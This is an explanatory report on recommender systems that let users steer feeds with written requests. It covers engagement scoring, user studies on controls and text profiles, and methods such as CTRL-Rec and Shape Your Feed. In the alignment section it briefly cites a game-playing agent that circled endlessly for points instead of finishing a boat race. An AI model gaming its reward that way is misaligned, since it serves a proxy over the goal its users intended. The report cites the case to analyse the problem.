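# Specifying recommendation goals in natural language: what users gain and how their intent is misread

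## How a recommender ranks items, and where a user's request enters

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or films, for a particular person. Facebook, Instagram and X use recommender systems to fill their main feeds. These systems work mostly by predicting from past behaviour, including what someone clicked, how long they watched and whom they follow. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have made it practical for users to also make requests in their own words, like "more posts about gardening, and fewer arguments". A request may apply for one evening or indefinitely. It has to work inside software designed around clicks, and it seldom states everything the person meant.

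### From inventory to feed

A recommender has too many items to examine each one closely for every person who opens an app, so it works in stages, starting with quick, rough ones. The first stage, retrieval, picks a few hundred or a few thousand candidates from the whole inventory. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) note in *CTRL-Rec*, a paper on steering recommendations with written requests, that this stage often has to search billions of items. The overview that X published with the code of its For You feed describes two pools of candidates: posts from accounts the person follows, and posts that a machine-learning model finds in the rest of the platform. X released that code on January 20, 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026).

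The system then scores each candidate, using a set of models to predict what the person would do on seeing it. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, lists the significant predictions, including how long the person will look at the post, whether they will like it, share it or take a screenshot, and how likely they are to click the "X" on it. The evidence behind each prediction is narrow and behavioural. For example, the prediction of a like is based partly on how many likes the person gave to posts on the same topic in the last 30 days and to posts by the same author in the last three months.

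Filtering removes items the platform will not show at all, and it can happen at more than one point. While gathering the inventory, Facebook leaves out posts that break its rules; X lists filtering after ranking. Many systems also re-rank, which means reordering candidates that retrieval has already found. Because re-ranking handles a short list, it can use a slower, more thorough model, but it cannot add items to the list. If someone asks for pottery videos but has never watched one, the list may not contain any.

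### The scoring rule

To turn several predictions into one order, platforms commonly use a weighted sum. In the notation of Carroll and colleagues, the score of item *i* for user *u* is

score(u, i) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(u, i)

Each fₖ is one signal, usually the probability that this user will take a particular action on this item, and wₖ is the weight of that signal. Some signals do not depend on the user, such as the probability that a post violates the platform's content standards.

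Suppose a platform predicts only likes and replies, and gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A friend's holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 1 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.30. A provocative political post with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply scores 1 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.45, so it ranks above the photo. If the platform cuts the reply weight to 3, the photo scores 0.23 and the political post 0.17, so the order flips even though the user and the predictions haven't changed. The two posts tie at a reply weight of 5.

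Real weights can be as lopsided as these. According to Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, a like counted half as much as a retweet in the code that Twitter partly published in 2023, and a reply counted far more than either. Platforms typically set the weights through A/B tests. The company shows different versions of the feed to different groups of users and compares them on an outcome it has chosen, so the weights reflect that outcome.

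The engagement score is the part of this sum that predicts interaction from past behaviour. In *Shape Your Feed*, a paper from Meta, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) call the whole arrangement "passive ranking". Its inputs are the item, the user's history and the current context. No term in the formula would change if the user in the example wrote "fewer arguments about politics".

### Stated and revealed preferences

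Economists distinguish between what people say they want, their stated preferences, and what their behaviour suggests they want, their revealed preferences. Feeds rely heavily on revealed preferences, first because behaviour provides more data. When Facebook added its "Show more" and "Show less" buttons, Meta (2022) explained that someone might click them once a month but like or comment on posts every day. A model learns far more easily from the daily signal. Behaviour can also reveal tastes that people don't think to mention. People will put only a small part of their preferences into words, as Carroll and colleagues observe, so a system has to infer the rest.

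But behaviour is ambiguous evidence. A person who watches a video to the end may have loved it or been waiting for it to get better. Habit makes behaviour even harder to interpret. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) describes a common failure in which people habitually engage with low-quality but "addictive" posts, and the algorithm then makes such posts more prominent. It proposes letting users tune the feed with written instructions, on the grounds that these express conscious goals.

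Stated preferences also have weaknesses. They go out of date, and people sometimes describe the viewer they would like to be, though this is not always an error. Korikov and Sanner (2024), in the textbook chapter *Large Language Model Driven Recommendation*, use "aspirations" for desires that do not match past behaviour but should still influence future recommendations. A record of clicks could not reveal these aspirations. It seems safest to treat both stated preferences and past behaviour as evidence about what a person wants, with different gaps.

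### What a language model adds

A conventional recommender represents each user and each item by an ID number and learns from the record of who interacted with what (Wang, Cui and colleagues' 2026 survey, *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*). From that record it computes an embedding for each item, a list of numbers that places two items close together when, roughly speaking, the same people liked both. This works well with plenty of data but poorly for an item that nobody has interacted with yet. The system also has no way to place a sentence, such as a user's request, among the item embeddings.

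A language model can turn a request and a film description into embeddings in the same space. In a toy version, each embedding has two numbers, one for how slow a film is and one for how sad. The request "slow, sad films" might have the embedding (0.8, 0.6), a slow, sad film (0.6, 0.8), and a slow, cheerful one (0.6, −0.8). Multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results measures how well each film fits the request. The sad film scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and the cheerful one scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely has such a clear meaning.

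Embedding requests and items separately is fast because the system can compute the embeddings of all its items in advance. When a new request arrives, the system only has to embed it and run a fast comparison against the stored items. A slower design feeds the request and the item description into the model together, which lets the model relate particular words in one to particular words in the other. Korikov and Sanner report that this is generally more accurate but takes much more computation, so it suits short lists.

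The most direct method is to ask a language model to estimate how well an item fits a user's request. This estimate is the request score. A conventional model can predict likes because it was trained on millions of them, but no platform has a record of which films people would pick for "the vibe of *Her*, but not about AI". A language model has learned from ordinary text what such a phrase means and what many films are like, so it can score films even for a request that wasn't in its training data. The method needs one query per item, which rules it out for an inventory of billions.

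Instagram said in a 2026 statement about its topic controls that language models can describe clusters of content in language people understand, which lets the app show users what it has inferred about them. Language models can also score posts without a user's request. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* lists how informative a post is among its signals, and that rating comes purely from a language model.

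Conventional methods based on behavioural data are still useful. In the studies Korikov and Sanner reviewed, they generally outperformed language models without special training where such data was plentiful, but the language models were competitive where the system knew almost nothing about the user. The language models also handled dislikes poorly. These models dated from 2024 or earlier, and today's are much stronger, but the finding about dislikes is worth retesting because so many requests are for less of something.

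A user's request can therefore enter the pipeline as a query during retrieval, as a term in the weighted sum, or as a late re-ranking or filtering step. *CTRL-Rec* adds a term to the sum and can also affect retrieval. *Shape Your Feed* does much of its processing late, on candidates that the production system has already scored.

### A short history

Efforts to let users talk back to a recommender predate language models. In critiquing systems, the user responded to a suggestion by asking for a change in one attribute, such as a lower price. In slot-filling systems, the user supplied values for a fixed set of attributes before the system searched. Researchers later used collections of conversations about films, such as the ReDial dataset, to train models that both held the dialogue and chose the item, though Xu and colleagues point out that most of this work assumed a static catalogue of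 books or films. *Recommendation as Instruction Following* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, May 2023) recast recommendation as a task in which the user writes an instruction and a language model carries it out. The paper reports that a fairly small model trained on 252,000 instructions beat several competitors, including GPT-3.5. But GPT-3.5 had also helped to generate those instructions from people's past purchases and reviews, so the result gives little evidence about how people phrase their own requests. Large consumer apps followed. Instagram introduced an editable list of inferred topics for its short videos in December 2025 and brought it to the main feed in June 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). In February 2026, Meta announced that users of Threads, its text-based network, could adjust their feed for three days by writing "Dear Algo" and a request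 in a public post (*Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature*, 2026). Plain-language control reached Facebook in October (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*).

### Words, intent and interests

Once a system accepts requests written as sentences, someone has to decide whether it should follow the literal request or the purpose behind it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible targets for an AI system. The differences are easiest to see in a single example. A person who sleeps badly after evenings of election news writes, "No more posts about the election."

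| Target | What the system does, on Gabriel's definition | In the election case |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Every post that mentions the election goes, including a notice that the local polling station has moved |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | Forecasts and quarrels go; the polling notice stays |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | Election posts keep coming, because the person always opens them |
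| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | The answer turns on facts the person lacks, such as how much other news the filter would remove |
| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for the person | The feed protects the person's sleep, perhaps by showing less of everything at night |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Other people's stakes count as well, including the public's stake in informed voters |

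In the recommendation industry, "interests" are the topics a person likes, but Gabriel uses the word to mean what is good for the person, which may have little to do with any topic.

Gabriel reports a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers against the extreme literalism of the first row, and gives the example of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. Closing what Gabriel calls the "instruction-intention gap" takes knowledge that the request does not contain, for example that people tired of election coverage may still plan to vote. But intentions can be misinformed or self-defeating, which is the argument for the rows further down the table. Revealed preferences are not enough, because many different sets of goals would explain the same behaviour, and because people also choose things that harm them. Appealing to well-being avoids some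 of those problems but creates another, at least for a feed. It is hard to tell a company that overrides a plain request for the user's own good from one that ignores it. Most practical work on written requests therefore aims at the second row, intent, meaning what the user wants the request to bring about.

This is a small, everyday case of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want or ought to want. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses clicks as its example of how developers align systems in practice, and describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough. Gabriel divides the problem into a technical part, how to make a system reliably follow a goal, and a normative part, which goal to choose. A written request to a feed raises both, because the ranking has to change as the user asked and somebody has to decide how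 far the request should outweigh years of clicks. Engagement also resembles the proxies that worry alignment researchers. Gabriel cites a program that trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners and learned to circle endlessly for points without finishing the race. A feed that maximises predicted replies can go wrong in the same way, as in the example of the political post above.

The small scale makes the problem easier to study, because a single bad recommendation usually does little harm, and the user sees the result within seconds and can try again. In one way, though, a feed is harder than the cases Gabriel mainly considers, which involve one person and one agent, because the platform has its own stake in the ranking. Instagram argues that giving people this control is good for its business. The test of that claim is a request that would lower the engagement score, and the company normally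 decides how much weight to give the request and the score.

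## What people can say in words that buttons and filters cannot capture

Most large platforms already put a "Not interested" or "Show less" button in the menu beside each recommendation, and let people mute words and accounts. Film and shopping sites also have filters for genre, date or price. How much a written request adds depends on how well these controls work and on what people want to say but can't express with them.

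### The buttons people already have

In 2021 and 2022, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested how well YouTube's buttons prevent unwanted recommendations. For *Does this button work?*, 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. The extension assigned them to groups at random (*Quantitative study*). For one group, the button did nothing. For four others, it sent YouTube one of the platform's own signals: a dislike, "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel", or an instruction to remove the video from the watch history. Mozilla counted how often YouTube then recommended videos similar to the rejected one. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations, removal from the watch history 29%, dislike 12%, and "Not interested" 11%.

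Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got a far better result from the same "Not interested" button. They had software agents simulate users. Each agent watched 40 videos on one topic, such as antitheism, then repeated a single action to try to clear that topic from its recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's videos from the homepage on average, more than any other method. None of the methods had much effect on the videos YouTube suggests beside the one playing.

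Differences between the two studies may explain why their results seem to conflict. The agents pressed the button whenever the topic appeared and did nothing else, while Mozilla's volunteers went on using YouTube and may have watched videos like the ones they had rejected. Mozilla also recorded suggestions from beside the player, where the agents had little success. Mozilla concedes, too, that one click perhaps should not suppress a whole topic. "Not interested" can probably clear a topic from the homepage if someone presses it persistently and avoids watching videos on that topic, but that is a lot to ask of a person who only wants to see fewer of them.

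Few people use the controls that platforms already offer. In a survey of 300 American adults who use YouTube, Liu and colleagues found that 44% did not know the "Not interested" button existed. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with specialists from seven large platforms, most of whom said that only a few percent of users touch any ranking control other than following accounts. The paper also cites a Facebook analysis in which people used about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones.

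People who rarely use these controls may still be unhappy with their feeds. According to an internal Meta document cited by Cunningham and colleagues, 0.72% of people hid their like counts when they had to choose this themselves, but 35% left them hidden when Meta had hidden them by default. Effort and habit evidently explain much of the gap. Some participants in the field study described below had made the effort and still failed. One had muted 30 keywords to keep politics off Bluesky, a social network similar to X, but political posts kept appearing.

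### Kinds of request

When someone presses a button, the system has to guess why. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, someone who likes a photo of a celebrity at the Grammys might like the Grammys, the artist or the dress. A filter avoids this guess, but it only works on properties the platform has already labelled. Words are most useful when the person's reason is not among the labels, or combines them in a way the menu does not allow.

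Tone is a common example, as in a request from Carroll and colleagues for posts that are "funny and witty but not mean". A topic filter has no setting for this, and a list of banned words cannot separate a cruel joke from a kind one that uses the same words. A platform can train a classifier for one quality, such as toxicity, and give users a slider to adjust it. But Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) point out in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* that the slider doesn't work for anyone who defines the quality differently from the platform.

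Other requests make exceptions within a topic or a person's posts. One Bluesky user wanted only the research posts from researchers they followed who also posted about politics. Unfollowing them would have removed the research too. Filters can express some exceptions by combining conditions with AND and NOT, but only if they can detect each condition. A participant in the study by Wang and colleagues wanted to remove personal attacks against an organisation, so they made one list of insulting phrases and another of phrases for organisations. The rule could check that a comment contained something from each list, but not that the insult was aimed at the organisation.

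A comparison lets people point to a known work without analysing it. When Carroll and colleagues tested CTRL-Rec, one request included "movies like Dune or Game of Thrones or Lord of the Rings". A "more like this" button can start from the same film, but users can't indicate which aspect of it matters. Someone who asks for a film like *Blade Runner* but comedic wants to keep some of its qualities and change another. Choosing "science fiction" and "comedy" from a menu would keep the genre but lose most of the film's other qualities.

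People find it hard to express aspirations with buttons because they have to see an item before they can respond to it. Carroll and colleagues describe a user who would like long, thoughtful videos about history but has rarely watched any. A person whose taste has changed from horror to documentaries can also explain this in a sentence, even though their viewing history may hold years of horror and only a week of documentaries.

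A request can also include a condition, such as "I do not want to see political content after 8pm". Pressing "Not interested" on a political post at 9pm does not indicate that the user would have welcomed the same post at breakfast. A platform could add topic controls for times of day, weekends and holidays, but it could not anticipate every condition people might set. If users can state conditions in their own words, the platform does not have to anticipate them, though the system still needs the facts to apply them. The 8pm rule, for example, requires the user's local time.

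People sometimes choose for a group. One participant in the CTRL-Rec study organised film nights and wanted something that friends who were doing PhDs and liked science fiction could enjoy together. The participant's account history contains nothing about the friends, and clicking on films to suit them would distort the participant's own later recommendations.

These kinds overlap, and the list is not complete. To produce training examples for CTRL-Rec, Carroll and colleagues had a language model write requests in ten categories, including similarity, aspiration, changing tastes, logical combinations and corrections such as "more diverse than lately". The categories reflect what the researchers expected people to ask for, so they don't show how often each kind occurs. Some requests also concern the whole feed, such as asking for half the recommendations to be of one type and half of another.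 CTRL-Rec does not handle these because it evaluates each film separately.

### What people wrote when they built their own feeds

The best evidence so far on what people ask for comes from a small field study. In *Bonsai*, El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026) gave 15 Bluesky users a tool for building feeds from written descriptions. The participants used it for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025 and made 36 feeds. Twenty covered two or more distinct topics, and the other 16 covered a single interest, such as college basketball.

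| What the prompt specified | Feeds (of 36) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Format or type of content | 23 | Links to research papers and code |
| Sources | 16 | Fewer posts from accounts with under 500 followers |
| Things to exclude or reduce | 15 | No mention of the United States |
| Language or place | 14 | Posts in Spanish only |
| Quality or engagement | 12 | Trustworthy, fairly neutral outlets |
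| Time | 10 | Posts from the last few hours |
| The user's own network | 6 | New accounts that the people I follow also follow |

The counts add up to 96, so the average feed combined between two and three of these specifications. A well-designed filter could handle many of them, such as language, date and follower count, which a platform can store and put in a menu. The table is therefore only modest evidence that people mostly want things that menus cannot express, though it has no separate counts for tone or exceptions within a topic.

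The clear benefit of using words was convenience. Bluesky users can already build feeds from keywords and logical rules with third-party tools, but one participant who had used such tools estimated that a feed that took five minutes to build in Bonsai would have taken hours with them. Another said that the older tools required writing Boolean operators, while Bonsai let them talk about what they wanted to see.

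The requests that are hardest to express with buttons and filters are mostly about what to exclude. One participant asked the system to avoid "outrage-farming content", and another wanted nothing sad, rude or controversial. Marianne Aubin Le Quéré, one of Bonsai's designers, says in *What happens when social media users take back control?* (Schwarz, 2026) that such subjective directions are "very hard to convey via keywords". A participant who had tried to block an academic's football posts with keywords found that this worked to some extent but was not specific enough.

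Besides precision, participants described a social benefit of putting their requests in words, which was that they could use the social buttons for social reasons. On an ordinary feed, a like or a reply also serves as an instruction to the algorithm. One participant told El Malki and colleagues that their likes and replies meant something other than "I want to see this more", and that it was a relief to use them without worrying about the effect on their feed. Others said they followed certain people out of professional courtesy and didn't particularly want to read their posts.

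Fourteen of the 15 participants were academics, and all were active Bluesky users willing to spend time on a feed-building experiment. They probably wrote longer and more precise requests than most people would.

### Two tests of words against filters

Carroll and colleagues compared written requests with filters directly, first in a simulation and then with people. The simulation, called a reachability test, measured how far a user could move a feed towards a particular goal. The researchers drew pairs of users at random from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and generated ten recommendations for each user from their ratings. One list served as the starting point and the other as the target. To compare two lists F₁ and F₂, the researchers averaged the embeddings of the ten films in each, giving ē₁ and ē₂, and calculated the cosine similarity:

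sim(F₁, F₂) = (ē₁ · ē₂) / (‖ē₁‖ ‖ē₂‖)

The result is 1 when the two averages point in the same direction, and falls as the lists grow less alike.

To test the filters under generous conditions, the researchers looked up the most common genres and decades in the target list, tried combinations of them on the starting list, and kept the combination that came closest to the target. For the written requests, a language model played the user. It compared the current recommendations with the target, wrote a request, received the new list and tried again, up to three times. It could start from the best combination of filters, from some of those filters or from none.

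Filters alone closed much of the distance, especially between users with very different tastes. Written requests then removed up to about 45% of the remaining distance for the more distant pairs and about 30% for the closest. For example, if filters had closed 80 of the 100 units between two feeds, a 45% cut would reduce the remaining 20 units to 11. The list also generally shared more films with the target, which suggests that the gain was not just an artifact of the embeddings.

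The simulated user could see the list it was trying to reach, which real users cannot do, and the researchers kept only its best attempt. The test shows that some wording can move a feed further than genre and decade filters can. The second test addressed whether a person with only a vague idea of what to watch that evening would find such wording.

For that test, the researchers recruited 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people log and rate films. Each participant spent eight minutes looking for films with only genre and decade filters, and eight minutes with the same filters plus written requests. The order varied between participants, and the researchers could compare each person's results across the two versions. Participants marked films as "Interested" or "Watched" and rated each version on seven-point scales.

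| Measure | With written requests | Filters only | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences | 6.2 | 3.2 | Yes |
| Control over recommendations | 5.4 | 4.4 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with recommendations | 5.7 | 4.9 | Yes |
| Effort | 3.6 | 3.4 | No |
| Share of films marked "Interested" | 0.16 | 0.14 | No |
| Share of films already watched | 0.05 | 0.15 | Yes |

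The largest gain was in how easily people could express themselves, and it was three times the gain in control. So some of what they said apparently did not affect the results, or at least they did not feel that it had. One participant said they understood the "vibe" they wanted but could not place it in a genre. Another wanted a good film about food that would help explain an anthropological problem.

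The liked share needs a more cautious reading. The difference of 0.02 among 19 people was not significant, so the true effect could be a gain or a small loss. The participants were also film enthusiasts, with a mean age of 27, who may be unusually good at describing films. Finally, the researchers set the request weight to 0.995, where 1 would mean ignoring past behaviour entirely. CTRL-Rec ranks films once by behaviour and once by the request, then blends the two rankings. If the weights add up to one, a film had to rank 199 places higher on behaviour to make up for ranking one place lower on the request. Behaviour therefore made little difference except among films that fitted the request about equally well. The study measured how people liked spending eight minutes with a feed that followed their words almost completely. A social media company would be unlikely to choose that setting for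 a main feed, and the study did not test a more even balance.

### Labelling, rules and prompts compared

Wang and colleagues compared free text with stronger alternatives than genre and decade menus. In their study, 37 people with no programming experience built personal filters for YouTube comments by labelling example comments to train a classifier, by writing keyword rules, and by writing prompts for GPT-4. They had 15 minutes with each method. Before building the filters, each person sorted 100 comments on gun-control videos into "keep" and "remove", so the researchers could check each filter against that person's own decisions.

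They scored the filters on recall, the share of unwanted comments that the filter removed, and precision, the share of removed comments that really were unwanted. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Prompts had the highest recall, 0.21 above labelling and 0.23 above rules. They also had the highest F1 score, 0.14 above labelling and 0.11 above rules. Precision was about the same for prompts and rules, and overall accuracy was nearly the same for all three methods.

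That last result makes the prompts' success less clear-cut. On average, people wanted to remove 35 of their 100 comments, so a 0.23 gain in recall over rules means that prompts removed roughly eight more unwanted comments. For accuracy to stay level, they must also have removed about eight more comments that the person wanted to keep. Some people would accept that, like the participant who reasoned that missing a good post hardly matters when there is so much else to read. Another participant preferred to let more through for fear of ending up in an echo chamber.

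Prompts were also quick. Their average F1 score reached 95% of its peak within five minutes, and people had to review only 53 comments, compared with 133 for labelling and 127 for rules. Reviewing fewer comments matters to someone who is building a filter because the comments upset them. But the prompts then stopped improving. Participants tended to add new categories of unwanted comment rather than narrow an existing instruction, which took more thought. The model dated from late 2023, and today's would probably interpret the prompts better, but a better model would not by itself make people more likely to narrow their instructions.

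People found different methods easiest depending on what they wanted. Prompts suited general preferences that people could define, such as removing calls for violence. Rules suited particular events; one participant said that if a bombing had affected them personally, they would simply make a short list of words to block. Labelling suited people who reacted to individual comments but could not state a principle. Although prompts had scored better, no method ranked significantly higher than the others when participants ranked them for use in real life.

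Many participants mixed the methods. They wrote prompts that were just lists of banned words, or pasted in comments as examples of what they meant. The study was about removing comments, and Wang and colleagues caution that finding things one wants is a different task, in which preferences are more fluid and intuitive. If so, labelling examples might suit an ordinary feed even better.

### Wishes that are hard to write down

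The Bonsai participants had the same difficulty describing tastes they could recognise. One tried to ask for a feed that matched their own sense of humour and found it "pretty hard to do". Another wanted to exclude posts that recommend a tool but are not quite advertisements, and had no name for them. A third said that describing a preferred feed reminded them of the American judge who could not define pornography but knew it when he saw it. Several wanted to give examples of posts they liked or disliked instead.

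Technical knowledge did not necessarily help. A participant who worked on language models hesitated over every prompt because they doubted the system could carry it out. El Malki and colleagues suggest no single remedy for the effort involved. Five participants were satisfied after minimal edits, and four worked hard on their feeds and thought it worthwhile. The other six found that their first feed fell short, and either stopped using it or built a different one. Language might suit needs too varied for any fixed menu, but Cunningham and colleagues record a similar worry from the platforms that people who rarely press a button may not write full sentences.

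People can be uncomfortable writing down some wishes, even when they are easy to word. One Bonsai participant wanted to see less about a political conflict that was harming their mental health, but felt wrong writing this down because the people living through the conflict could not ignore it. Another knew that their ordinary feed was already an echo chamber, but still said that "it just feels bad to explicitly write these rules". Scrolling past the same posts would have had much the same effect without making either of them state a position. A system that relies only on written requests will miss wishes like these, while one that learns only from behaviour will learn them without the person deciding whether they endorse them.

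People may also leave things out on purpose. A participant in the Letterboxd study cut back a detailed request, explaining that "I don't want to just be given exactly what I want". They called this "deliberately underspecifying". Another typed only "Find older movies I would like" and was pleased to get films they had never heard of. Both requests left room for surprise, and more detail would have served these users less well.

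## Turning a request into a ranking

Suppose someone types "more climate policy news, but nothing depressing" into a news feed. The feed's developer has to decide what to store, how to score posts against it, and how to weigh those scores against the engagement score. These decisions constrain one another. A system that stores only topics cannot score posts by how depressing they are, and even an excellent scoring method cannot surface a post that the system never retrieved.

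### Storing the request

The simplest option is to store the user's sentence and apply it whenever the feed loads. CTRL-Rec works this way, and Carroll and colleagues intend it both for standing rules such as "Never recommend me war movies" and for requests that apply to a single evening. Storing the sentence preserves all its detail, and the user can recognise it later and delete it. But if the user then adds "no climate stories this week, please", the system needs a rule for which sentence applies and for how long. Threads avoids part of this problem by making each request expire after three days.

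A natural-language profile can hold old and new wishes in one text. Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, proposed replacing the embedding that represents a user with a short written summary. In their design, a language model writes the summary from the user's ratings or other behaviour, the user corrects it, and the recommender ranks items using the summary alone. This restriction matters because if the recommender could also use the original behaviour, deleting a sentence from the summary might change very little.

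In one example, an imaginary film fan disliked *The Hangover*. The first summary of their tastes includes "I don't like romantic comedies", and the recommendations include *The Waterboy*. The fan edits the summary to rule out drunken behaviour and young people's antics and to allow "more refined romantic comedies", and *Roman Holiday* then appears. A thumbs-down could have rejected *The Waterboy*, but it could not have corrected the mistaken inference about romantic comedies.

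Radlinski and colleagues point out that a profile needs different handling from a search query, because an item has to match only some of the separate interests in a profile, while a search result must usually meet all of the query's conditions at once. The climate request is like a query, because a post should be about climate policy and also not be depressing. If the system stores the two halves as separate entries in a profile that already includes football, a cheerful football clip could match on "nothing depressing" alone.

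Meta's Shape Your Feed keeps a semi-structured record instead of free prose. The record lists a user's interests and dislikes in words, with a strength for each. Xu and colleagues describe four operations that update the record when a new request arrives.

| Step | What it does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| De-duplication | Merges similar entries | "Climate policy" and "climate legislation" become one entry |
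| Strengthening | Emphasises recurring topics | A third request for climate policy raises its strength |
| Conflict resolution | Removes contradictory entries | An old "less climate news" disappears |
| Semantic expansion | Adds related interests | "Renewable energy" joins the list |

These steps keep the record short and consistent, but each involves a guess. Expansion is probably the riskiest for the climate request. Adding "renewable energy" might please the user, but adding "extreme weather" would bring in the stories they wanted to avoid. The system also logs earlier requests and the resulting profiles, so an update can reflect how the person's wishes have changed.

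Automatic updates can also undo a user's edits. A user might delete "reality TV", watch one clip that a friend sent, and find the entry back the next day. Radlinski and colleagues suggested keeping preferences the user has confirmed separate from those the system has only inferred. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that does this on Instagram and Facebook. Inferred interests can expire when the activity behind them fades, but a user's own additions and removals stay until the user changes them.

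The separation is useful because people often watch things they don't want on their profile. When 393 users reviewed 7,261 displayed interests, they rated about 88.5% as accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% reflected content they had viewed without being interested, and 29% reflected passing interests. To limit such errors, CLEAR infers an interest only when at least three events in a user's history support it. In a separate test against reference profiles written by a language model, this rule raised the share of correct interests from 69.9% to 77.4%, but cut the share of reference interests that CLEAR kept from 46.2% to 28.7%. Users can add an interest without supporting events, since it may be new.

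CLEAR's entries are labels such as "Painting", so a request for "climate policy" fits the format well. Facebook's October control similarly lets people add or remove interests by writing to a chatbot, according to Hutchinson. But "nothing depressing" does not name an interest, so a developer who wants to follow it needs a separate field for tone or has to keep the original sentence beside the label.

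### What a text profile costs in accuracy

A profile of a few hundred words cannot hold everything in a long viewing history. Yet *SteerEval* (2026), a framework for testing profile-based recommenders, reports that most earlier work found them as accurate as existing systems, and sometimes more accurate. This seems to depend on whether the recommender still uses behavioural data.

Penaloza, Wu and Gouvert (2024), in *TEARS*, tested this with summaries of about 170 to 180 words, which language models wrote from up to 50 of each person's ratings. One part of TEARS turns the summary into an embedding, z_text. A conventional recommender turns the ratings into another, z_ratings. TEARS then mixes the two:

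z = α z_text + (1 − α) z_ratings

Training brings each user's summary embedding and ratings embedding closer together, so that the same final stage can turn any mixture of the two into a ranking. The weight α sets the mixture, from only the ratings at 0 to only the summary at 1.

The researchers measured recall, roughly the share of the films a person later rated highly that appeared in the system's top 20. On one MovieLens dataset, a version that used only the summaries scored 0.26 or 0.27, depending on which language model wrote them. A simple count of the genres each person liked did slightly better, at 0.28. The best conventional recommender scored 0.30, and mixing it with the summaries raised this to between 0.31 and 0.32. The summaries therefore helped when combined with behavioural data but were a poor replacement for it.

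To test steerability, Penaloza and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo swap the favourite and least favourite genres in each person's summary. Recommendations changed more when the system gave the text more weight, but accuracy was highest at an intermediate weight. GPT-4-turbo also made smaller edits, replacing one sentence with a hint at the plot or themes of a film ranked between 100th and 500th. These films typically rose by tens of places, but a user still wouldn't see a film that climbed from 300th to 250th. No real users edited a summary in these tests.

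Relying on text reduces ranking accuracy more for some kinds of items than for others. Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, used language models to write profiles from film trailers, photographs of clothes, and songs. They adapted seven conventional recommenders to use these profiles. Switching one of them, EASE, to text cut ranking accuracy by about 6% for films, 16% for clothes and 28% for songs. Songs may be harder to describe in a way that predicts what a listener will like, though the music catalogue was also the largest.

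Longer profiles improve recommendations up to a point. *End-to-end Training for Recommendation with Language-based User Profiles* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2024) trained a language model to write better profiles. The model wrote two profiles for each user, and training favoured the one that led the recommender to rank the user's next choice higher. Raising the maximum length from 64 to 128 tokens (words or fragments of words) increased the accuracy measure from 0.032 to 0.044, but going from 256 to 512 added only about 0.001. A profile of around 200 words is probably long enough for the recommender and still short enough for a user to check.

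Training profiles for accuracy could make them useful to the recommender but unintelligible to people. Gao and colleagues discouraged this by penalising the model for drifting from its original way of writing. They then showed people a profile and asked which of two films the user had watched next. People chose correctly 58.9% of the time with the trained profiles and 54.7% with untrained ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Guessing would give 50%, so neither kind of profile helped people much. The researchers did not test whether editing these profiles steers the recommendations, leaving that for later work.

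Recommenders can misread dislikes when they are trained mostly on positive preferences. In the datasets behind *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024), the average rating was 4 out of 5, so the vast majority of the profiles contained only positive preferences. Öncel and colleagues changed "the user enjoys horror" to "the user dislikes horror", and did the same for other genres. Only a version of the recommender trained on profiles with dislikes consistently recommended less of the genre. A developer who wants to support requests like "nothing depressing" should train on such requests, because general knowledge of English may not be enough.

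### Scoring posts against the request

A language model can produce the request score one item at a time. Carroll and colleagues ask it to rate each item from 1 to 5, then average the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model gives a probability of 0.2 to a rating of 3, 0.5 to 4 and 0.3 to 5, the score is 3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.3 = 4.1. This separates items that would all have received a 4 if the model had given a single rating. But scoring ten million items for one request takes ten million calls to the model.

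CTRL-Rec does this expensive scoring in advance, on a sample of requests and films, and then trains two embedding models to imitate the results. If v(u, i, r) is how satisfied user *u* would be with item *i* given request *r*, then

v(u, i, r) ≈ f(u, r) · g(i)

The function f turns the user and the request into one embedding, and g turns a description of the item into another. The dot product compares the two, as in the earlier example of slow, sad films. Gemini wrote requests and Llama 3.1 70B scored films against them, which gave 220,000 training examples. Claude 3.5 summarized each film's plot, tone and likely audience, because a title alone carries little information.

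The system stores every g(i) in advance, so it has to compute only one new embedding for each new request. For ten million items and 1,000 simultaneous requests, Carroll and colleagues estimate that this approach would probably be at least 100 million times more efficient than direct scoring.

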